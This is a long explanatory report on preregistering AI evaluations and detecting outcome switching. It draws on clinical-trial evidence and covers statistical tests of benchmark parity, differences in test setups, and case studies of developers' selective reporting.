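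Wider registration has not obviously made switching rarer. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) reports that only four of 559 published trials (0.7%) were unregistered, compared with 89 of the 323 (28%) that Mathieu and colleagues examined. Yet among the 389 with clear outcomes registered in advance, 130 (33%) had a changed primary outcome, close to the 31% that Mathieu and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because the samples come from different journals and fields. The TARG Meta-Research Group pooled 70 audits covering 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29% and 37% had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of those audits did not record whether the authors had disclosed the change, so the share of undisclosed switches is probably lower.

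### Whether registration and checklists work

The most quoted evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). All the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

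Registration and publication date therefore coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials with a placebo group barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Industry sponsorship would be expected to push results the other way. But they accepted that better routine care may have made it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and they said their design cannot establish a cause.

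Their list of trials raises two further doubts. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so registration there cannot have committed the researchers to particular outcomes at the outset, and could at most have limited what they reported at the end. The kind of outcome also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than the rate of deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Only four of the 25 later trials used one of these easier measures as a primary outcome.

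The paper's best support for registration is that researchers in 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared primary outcome, some of them could have presented that benefit as the main result.

With a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

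The 52-point gap is large, but it does not isolate the effect of a fixed plan. The journal also promises to publish whatever the researchers find, which removes the incentive to find a positive result and keeps failed predictions from going unpublished. Researchers also choose whether to use the format, and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt. The comparison therefore supports little more than Scheel and colleagues' claim that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a "plausible factor".

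The main evidence on checklists is a 2012 review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, which drew on 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It found that reporting was more complete on 25 of 27 measures in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. Hopewell and colleagues, who maintain the checklist, concede that this does not prove endorsement caused the difference. Endorsing journals may also have more staff, stricter reviewers or more experienced authors.

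A journal's endorsement of CONSORT can mean very little in practice, as the COMPare results show. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* distinguishes journals that mention CONSORT in their instructions from those that make authors submit a completed checklist.

Requiring registration may do more. In *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, the primary outcomes differed from the registered ones in 13 of 38 papers (34%) from journals that required registration and 19 of 33 (58%) from journals that did not. The sample is small, the p-value is 0.048, and the two groups of journals may differ in other ways. A trial described by the TARG Meta-Research Group found no effect on discrepancies from sending peer reviewers information about the study's registration.

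### What carries over to model releases

The four-part definition of an outcome applies to model releases almost unchanged. A developer planning to test whether a model refuses harmful requests could specify the share of requests it answers, the comparison with the previous model, the method of averaging across topics, and the exact model version, which replaces the time point. The rule on changes also applies, so a developer may replace a faulty benchmark if it discloses the change and explains why. Developers can follow both rules with little effort and without a law or journal requiring them.

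The distinction between primary and secondary outcomes is harder to apply to model releases. The trials in COMPare had an average of 1.4 planned primary outcomes and 12.2 secondary ones. A model release may come with dozens of scores, and developers rarely say in advance which one they will use to judge whether a claim is true. If no score is designated as primary, readers cannot tell whether one has been promoted or demoted. Without an earlier list of the planned tests, they also cannot tell whether any were dropped or added.

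A model evaluation also has a less clear starting point than a trial. A trial begins when the first patient enrols, and it has no results before then. A developer can run a benchmark on unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and may have a good idea of the final score before writing any plan. A dated plan for a model evaluation therefore has to state what the developer had already run.

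Medical editors could make registration nearly universal because researchers need journals to publish their trials. An AI developer publishes its announcement on its own website, where no editor can refuse it for lack of a registered plan. COMPare is a reason not to expect too much of editors, since they did not publish most of its letters. But Goldacre and his colleagues could write those letters only because they could compare the papers with registry entries and protocols. Most model releases have no such record for outsiders to check.

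## Registering an AI evaluation before the results and spotting switched outcomes

An AI developer can preregister an evaluation by writing down, before testing a model, which tests it will run and which results would support its claims, then depositing the plan somewhere that shows the date. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and workshops on it at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions.

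### Why the list of tests matters

Suppose a developer compares a new model with a rival on 20 benchmarks, and the two models are equally good. If there are no ties and the benchmarks are independent, each result is a coin toss. The chance that the new model wins at least seven is one minus the chance that it wins six or fewer:

P(at least 7 wins) = 1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 + 38,760) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.94

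The developer can then publish a chart of seven benchmarks, all of which its model wins. If the developer had named those seven in advance, a model with an even chance of winning each would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning them all. When the developer picks the seven after seeing the results, even a weaker model, with a 40% chance of winning each benchmark, would get at least seven wins 75% of the time.

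Real benchmarks are not independent, since a model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on others. This lowers the 94% and raises the 1%, but the developer still gains a lot by choosing the benchmarks after seeing the results. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that the largest developers give very little information in recent system cards about why they report particular benchmarks or whether they ran others.

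### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

PREP-Eval (Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations) has six phases and adapts a procedure that data-mining teams have used since the 1990s.

1. **Goals.** The team states why it is running the evaluation, what it will measure and what would count as success, including how much uncertainty it will accept. It also lists its resources and asks whether its own expectations could bias the design.

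2. **Design.** The team reviews the available tests and justifies its choice on grounds other than popularity. It then specifies the analysis, including the figures it will compute and how it will measure their uncertainty.

3. **Plan.** The team writes all this up, circulates it for comment and deposits it in a repository that records the date. The deposit can be public or open only to chosen readers, and can leave out sensitive details.

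4. **Data collection.** The team may run a small pilot first, and records anything it changes as a result. During the full run, it logs the model version, settings, times and error messages.

5. **Analysis.** The team looks over the data and carries out the planned analysis. It may change the analysis if it finds a problem, but it must document the change and the reason.

6. **Conclusions.** The team compares its findings with the success criteria from the first phase. It then deposits a final report beside the plan and explains every deviation.

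One of the worked examples shows why the registration date matters. Carro and colleagues recast a published study as a plan. In the study, researchers searched for prompts that make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. The plan defines success as raising the share of false statements from 30% to above 70%, and the study reached 74%. But the researchers had not registered a plan, and Carro and colleagues reconstructed this one from the finished paper, so it can't show that anyone chose the 70% threshold before seeing the result. The study also used only 100 generated prompts, so the margin of error is about nine points and the true rate could be below 70%.

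Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what developers report. They leave open who would receive and manage the plans. They also advise against using it for routine tests, purely exploratory work or evaluations on very short timelines. The last exception could rule out many release evaluations, unless the developer writes the plan while the model is still in training.

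### What a release plan should fix

PREP-Eval has to suit any kind of AI evaluation, so it describes the plan's contents only in general terms. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a more specific template for experiments that treat language models as participants. The table adapts both to a model release.

| Item | What the plan should state | What it prevents |
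|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) or, if training is unfinished, the rule for choosing one | Testing several checkpoints and reporting the best |
| Benchmarks | Every benchmark the developer will run, with a commitment to report them all | Leaving out losses |
| Test setup | Prompts word for word, tools, sampling settings, scoring code and any model that acts as judge | Rewording prompts until the score rises |
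| Compute budget | The maximum tokens, attempts and time per question, for every model in the comparison | Giving the new model more attempts than its rivals |
| Primary outcome | The one score that will decide each claim | Promoting another score that came out well |
| Parity margin | The largest shortfall that will still count as equal | Calling any gap "within range" |
| Exclusions | How to treat refusals, crashes, unreadable answers and faulty questions | Discarding failures after seeing them |
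| Earlier results | Tests already run on this model or unfinished versions of it, and how many prompts the team tried | Presenting a known result as a prediction |
| Deviations | Where the developer will log each change, with the date, the reason and whether it had seen results | Changing the plan silently |

The test setup needs as much detail as the list of benchmarks. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in the model family, system prompt, question wording and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion about whether language models share this bias.

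A plan can allow for things the developer doesn't yet know, as long as it states in advance what the developer will do in each case. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a researcher commits to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and to using harder questions if it exceeds 90%.

### Dating a plan without revealing it

A developer that doesn't want rivals to read its plan before the launch can publish a hash of the plan instead, which is a short string that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that matches it.

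The developer adds a long random number to the finished plan and publishes a hash of the file. Without the random number, a rival could hash likely plans until one matched. After the results are in, the developer releases the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the two hashes. To prove the date, the developer can post the hash in a public log or send it to a timestamping service, which returns it with a signed date.

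PRML is a free tool for registering an AI evaluation before the results are known. The user fills in nine fields, including the metric, the pass threshold and the dataset, and the software hashes the file and obtains a timestamp. The timestamp proves only that the file existed by a certain date. A company could still run the test on Monday, timestamp its plan on Tuesday and announce the result on Wednesday. The developer's claim that this "proves the bar was locked first" is therefore too strong. The claim appears in an appeal on the funding site Manifund, where the developer also acknowledges that PRML cannot yet tie a plan to evidence from the run and asks for $13,000 to build that link.

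The date is more convincing if it comes before the company could have had some part of the evaluation, such as benchmark questions that an outside tester releases only after receiving the hash.

An AI developer can instead deposit the plan itself with a third party. The Open Science Framework, a public repository, dates a plan and keeps it hidden until the researchers release it. An auditor or regulator can also read the plan, ask for changes and later compare it with the announcement, which they couldn't do with only a hash. But the AI developer must trust the third party with its secrets. An assurance firm told PRML's developer that the firm's assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which would make a separate tool less necessary.

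Neither method helps if there is no threshold to record. A Singapore testing programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but when PRML's developer read all 29 of its published case studies, he could work out the decision rule in only three. He has a product to sell, but he published his reading of each document for others to check. The appeal also reports that another project found no preregistration recorded for any of 635 benchmarks.

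The funding page contains a good example of a logged deviation. The developer had promised to stop seeking money for PRML if it failed a test of demand by 1 December 2026. On 29 August he added a dated correction that moved the deadline to 1 February 2027, allowed new kinds of evidence and gave the reason. Readers can see that the test became easier to pass and judge his reason.

### Registering a test for the next model

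Anyone can run an experiment on a released language model and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for studies that use a language model to take measurements, such as classifying documents. The researcher settles the method on current models and registers it, with a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released after registration.

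The protocol is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a finding that many came from an AI would be false. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time.

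The team ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It counted a result as a false finding if the model attributed at least 3% of reviews to AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
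| Share of all usable results that were false findings | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

The last row gives a baseline for the percentages above it. In the diary task, 27% of the configurations that had produced a false finding did so again on the next model, slightly above the baseline of 24% for all usable results. A dishonest researcher would therefore have gained almost no advantage on the new model by picking a configuration that had worked on the old one. In the review task, doing so still gave some advantage, as 26% carried over against a baseline of 12%.

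The 53% threshold is also very low. A model guessing at random on each pair of diaries would reach it 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the 44 false findings reached. Many of the findings that the protocol "blocked" in this task may have been lucky results that did not repeat, so the 72.7% is weaker evidence about determined cheating than it seems.

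The team also followed its own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok. In the retrospective data, the protocol blocked at least 60% of false findings even when the researcher registered the configuration with the strongest false result, or the one that had produced false findings most often before. The wait for a new model averaged 14.5 days.

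For release claims, this protocol suits outsiders best. Someone who doubts a developer's claims about steering can register a test before the developer releases its next model. The developer has the model long before release, so registering a test before that date wouldn't show that it didn't already know the results. But developers often use a language model as the judge, as Guide Labs did for its steering results, so a developer could commit to having answers scored by the next qualifying model from another company.

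### Looking for selective reporting in the scores

Without plans to compare, researchers can still look for signs of selective reporting in the scores themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty:

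score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Researchers can use the formula to estimate a model's capability separately from two sets of benchmarks and compare the estimates.

Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score with ten on which none had. They chose only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two sets similar in difficulty. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report, or report only flattering scores, models should look more capable on the first set.

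They did, but only by 0.12 units, which is between two and three months of progress at the paper's estimated rate for leading models, 0.55 units a year. The team randomly divided the benchmarks many times to see how often a gap that large would arise by chance. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale, so the gap was not statistically significant.

This is only mildly reassuring. Nineteen benchmarks are a small sample for detecting a modest effect, and the data end in 2025. The analysis would also miss much of the selective reporting that matters to someone reading a single announcement, because a benchmark counts as published for every model once any of the eight developers has reported a score on it. Suppose one company leaves out a coding benchmark on which its model did badly, but a rival reports it. The benchmark still counts as one of the nine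 published ones, and if an outsider has measured the first company's bad score, that score makes the gap smaller. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of its five authors.

### Guide Labs' results from December to August

A checker can also compare a developer's successive documents, as COMPare did with trial protocols and papers. Guide Labs described its work on interpretable models in a December 2025 post by Ismail and colleagues, its February 2026 announcement, and a June web page and an August paper that share a title. The table lists each document's comparators and headline results. A dash means the measure is not among that document's headline results.

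| Comparator or measure | December | February | June and August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide Labs' own models without the concept layer | Compared | — | Compared | Kept |
| Models from other developers | — | LLaMA2-7B, DeepSeek-7B and others | Six models | Added |
| Training compute of those models | — | 2–10 times Steerling-8B's | 2–16 times | Range widened |
| Benchmarks | Five | Seven | Seven | Four kept, one dropped, three added |
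| Detection of known concepts | Flat as models grow | 96.2% AUC | Improves | Kept |
| Separation between parts of the hidden state | Improves | — | Improves | Kept, but defined differently |
| Token control: how far a concept's influence is focused on its top ten tokens | Flat | — | — | Dropped |
| Probing gap: how much better a probe detects concepts in the concept layer than in the residual | Holds | — | — | Dropped |
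| Share of predictions that comes from concepts | — | Over 84% | Improves | Added |
| Effect of removing the residual | — | "Small" | — | Added, then dropped |
| Match between concepts and their labels | — | — | Improves | Added |

The choice of benchmarks affected how Steerling-8B ranked. The December post used HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which test common sense and school science. The June table from Madsen and colleagues leaves out OpenBookQA and adds MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and two mathematics tests. On the four benchmarks used both times, Steerling-8B averages 65.7, below all six rivals, including LLaMA2 (68.5) and DeepSeek (68.3). On the full June set of seven, it beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek.

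There is an innocent explanation for the new benchmarks. In the August paper, Madsen and colleagues write that they trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics. That gave them a reason to test mathematics, and the small models in the December experiments would probably have scored close to zero on such tests. But this extra training can't explain changes after February, because the two token counts add up to the 1.35 trillion in the announcement.

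The wider compute range comes from one model, LLaMA3 8B, which used about 16 times Steerling-8B's compute in the June table. The other five used two to five times as much. None used about ten times, so Guide Labs may have changed a comparator or revised an estimate since February. The "16" makes the comparison sound more demanding than it is, because LLaMA3 averages 60.0, while OLMo 2 averages 67.3 with about four times Steerling-8B's compute.

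The main message also changed. In December, Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small constant loss in performance. By June, the message was that capability and interpretability improve together. The two messages are compatible, since the June page still reports a small fixed loss, but the evidence about interpretability changed. Only one of December's four measures clearly improved as models grew, whereas all four of June's did. Token control and the probing gap, which had not clearly improved, were replaced by two measures that did. If this had been a clinical trial, COMPare would have counted two omitted outcomes and two added ones.

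Again, there are innocent explanations. The December experiments used three model sizes in each family, while the later ones covered a thousandfold range of compute, which makes a slow improvement easier to see. The design also changed after December, when the model rebuilt its hidden state entirely from known and unknown concepts. The February version added a separate residual pathway that bypasses the concepts, so it became worth measuring how much of a prediction came through that pathway.

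Guide Labs registered no plan for these evaluations, so nobody can show that it switched outcomes. The December post reports finished experiments and doesn't say how the company would judge Steerling-8B. A checker can report that the headline measures changed and that the new ones suited the later message better, but can't say that Guide Labs chose them for that reason. The checker can also ask for the missing results, and anyone with the released weights can run OpenBookQA.

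### Objections to registration

Carro et al. and Vaccaro both say that researchers who register a plan may still explore as much as they like if they identify which results they had planned. This addresses many researchers' worry that a plan will stop them exploring. A developer that notices an unexpected ability in its model can report it as unplanned, say what else it tried, and then register a test of that ability on new tasks. If the ability looks dangerous, the developer should report it at once and confirm it later.

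Vaccaro also discusses an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Vaccaro's reply is more persuasive for model releases, because outsiders often cannot rerun a developer's tests.

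Some plans contain hazardous details, such as the tasks in a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing only a hash of the plan would keep these details secret, but the developer could never release the file for the public to check. It could instead hash the hazardous part separately, publish the rest, and let a government institute or another trusted body read the whole plan. The public would see the primary outcome and the threshold, but would have to rely on that body to check the tasks.

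The hardest problem is a developer that registers many plans and reveals only one. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven benchmarks from 20. With a short program, a developer could register a plan for each choice, wait for the results and then reveal one in which its model wins all seven, with a genuine timestamp. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. This makes cheating riskier but depends on their honesty. A registry could also require the developer's name and the model's name on every deposit, number the plans for each model and reveal all of them on the release date.

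## Checking a claim of benchmark parity

Developers often claim benchmark parity to support a further claim, for example that a model is easier to interpret and no less capable. To test for parity, a checker needs a parity margin (the largest gap that still counts as parity), fixed in advance, and a calculation that can rule out a larger gap.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

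The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its creators could have asked, so two equally good models will rarely get the same score. A conventional significance test calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the models were equally good. "No significant difference" can mean that the models are equally good, or that the benchmark had too few questions to detect a difference.

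Suppose a new model answers 60% of 50 questions correctly and its rival answers 72%. The 12-point gap is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 30 points behind the rival to 6 points ahead. If developers could call this parity, they would have a reason to test on as few questions as possible.

A very large test, by contrast, can detect very small drops in accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports a drop of 0.79%, with a p-value of about 0.00002, after researchers stored some of a Llama model's internal values less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The drop is almost certainly real, but few users would notice it.

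### The equivalence test

An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and it supports parity only if the data rule that out.

1. Fix the margin *m* before seeing the results.
2. Compute the difference *D*, the new model's score minus the rival's, and its standard error (SE).
3. Compute the 90% confidence interval, *D* ± 1.645 × SE.
4. Accept parity only if the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*. If the claim is only that the new model is "no worse", check only that the lower end is above −*m*.

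Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests", or TOST. It uses a 90% interval because each end is a separate test with a 5% risk of wrongly passing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

The standard error depends on whether the checker has each model's result on every question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for both cases. When models *A* and *B* answer *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, the formulas become:

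unpaired SE = √[(*p_A*(1 − *p_A*) + *p_B*(1 − *p_B*)) / *n*]

paired SE = √[(*d* − *D*²) / *n*]

Here *p_A* and *p_B* are the two scores, and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the models answers correctly.

Suppose the new model scores 70% on 1,000 questions and its rival scores 72%. Exactly one model is right on 15% of the questions, the new model on 65 and the rival on 85.

| | Unpaired | Paired |
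|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% interval | −5.3 to +1.3 | −4.0 to 0.0 |
| Parity at a 3-point margin? | No | No |
| Parity at a 5-point margin? | No | Yes |

A conventional test at the 5% level finds no significant difference with either method, but the new model shows parity in only one of the four cases.

Pairing narrows the interval because both models get many of the same questions right or wrong, and those questions don't help show which model is better. In this example, the new model would pass the 5-point margin as long as the two models' results differed on less than about a third of the questions.

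Few developers publish the results for individual questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller or cheaper copy, was equivalent to the original. None of the claims stated a numerical margin in advance or came with the individual answers for the tests it relied on. A checker can still compute the unpaired interval from the two scores and the number of questions. This interval is nearly always wider than the paired one, so a pass is trustworthy, but a failure may only mean that the checker needs better data.

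Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German. When Miller treated each problem as a single cluster, the standard error of a model's score nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

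A model may also give different answers when asked the same question again. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging lowers the paired standard error on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, from about 4 points to 1–2 points.

These problems can change the conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small. If the paired error in the example were 40% too small, the correct interval would be −5.4 to +1.4, and the new model would also fail the parity test at the 5-point margin.

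### Choosing the margin and the number of questions

The margin depends on how large a loss users would accept, so no formula can supply it. The engineers' guide suggests basing it on a practical limit, such as a service contract or the known noise of the measurement, instead of choosing a round number. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between the top group of models and the next was 30–48 points. It also repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points so that readers who disagree with that choice can see whether the answer changes.

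Two scores can count as equivalent despite a gap that matters to the user if the margin is wide. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested 12 models for equivalence between the two languages with a margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, although four had a statistically detectable gap of up to 4.8 points. A user who cared about a 3-point difference could not call those results equivalent.

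*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is a good example of reporting. The researchers wanted to show that a cheaper system could match stronger models at turning 635 written rules into workflows, and they set a margin of 5 points in advance. The system passed at that margin against GPT-5.2. It passed against Claude Opus 4.6 only at 7 points, so they reported "near-parity" rather than a match.

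The margin also determines how many questions the test needs. If two models are truly equal, the number that gives a "no worse" test an 80% chance of passing is:

*n* = *d* × (2.49 / *m*)²

If two equally accurate models disagree on 15% of questions, the test needs about 370 questions for a margin of 5 points, 1,030 for 3 points and 9,300 for 1 point. If the new model is really 2 points worse, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,030 questions instead of 370.

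Singh uses the same formula for the two-sided test, but the chance of passing is then only 60%, because the interval has to stay within both the upper and lower limits. Replacing 2.49 with 2.93 brings the chance back to 80% and raises the number of questions needed from 1,030 to about 1,430.

A model that passes may still not be interchangeable with its rival. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong.

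### Same model, different test setup

The calculation is valid only if the two scores come from matching test setups. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, the setup has affected scores more than almost any difference between leading models.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tests models in two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep as it plays. In the adapted one, the provider's own system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

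OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News outlets compared this with the 7.8% that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different setups and acknowledged that the outlet had made the same comparison itself. Under the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

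OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes giving Sol retained reasoning and condensed histories. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The right setup depends on the claim. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises scoring every model's answers the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A customer who will use OpenAI's own system has good reason to look at the adapted score, but supporting a parity claim requires either the standard score for both models or the adapted score for both.

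The choice can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two posts from that month by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The first comparison also has a ceiling problem, because two models that score close to 100% will look equal even if one is much better at harder games.

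Less obvious settings also affect scores. Singh scored identical output from a model twice, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, has two common formats. In one, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the other, the prompt omits the list, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer separately. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argues that the second format is the main reason the test looks hard for modern models. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, calls an ARC-Challenge score "generally uninterpretable" without these details.

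### Comparators, versions and questions

A developer can also make parity easier to claim by choosing an old or weak comparator, so a checker should record each comparator's release date and look for newer models of similar size and training cost. If the developer copied the rival's score from another document, the test setups may not match. If the developer reran the rival, it may have put less effort into finding good prompts for the rival than for its own model. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) uses a sensible rule for two families of rival models, giving the better of Meta's own result and any published one.

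The released model must also be the one that earned the score. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 by citing its high rank on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for chat, not the one it released. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

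Testing many versions and reporting the best score inflates the result even without any such mismatch. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a true score of 70%, on 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 72.2% on average. The real gain is smaller because the versions answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. A developer can avoid this inflation by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

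Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, can also produce false parity. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 could fill in hidden answer options from MMLU 57% of the time. The best check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the gap between the models stays the same.

A developer's access to the questions matters for the same reason. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it highlighted the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, that the two organisations kept this secret until the announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Readers at the time didn't know there was a risk that OpenAI had trained on them, though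 none of this shows that it did.

Faulty questions can also make two models look closer than they are. If a quarter of a test's questions are impossible, a 4-point gap on the sound ones shrinks to 3 points overall. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The true share may be lower, since many of the agent's findings did not match faults that people had confirmed in the same benchmarks. But removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models.

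Models with similar scores across many benchmarks can also differ in how well they do real work. Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, put GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly level in November 2026. That month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported the results of giving both models tasks from the organisation's own work and grading their output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The tasks came from a single research organisation, so the gap may be different in other jobs, but the result is still a good reason to limit a parity claim to the tests behind it.

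### Steerling-8B's benchmark evidence

In the February announcement, Guide Labs called Steerling-8B "competitive". In the August paper, Madsen and colleagues reported that the model performed within about 10% of its peers' average. The table gives the paper's scores, in per cent, and adds the peers' mean.

| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | LLaMA2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Gemma 1 7B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Mean of the six peers |
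|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 58.9 |
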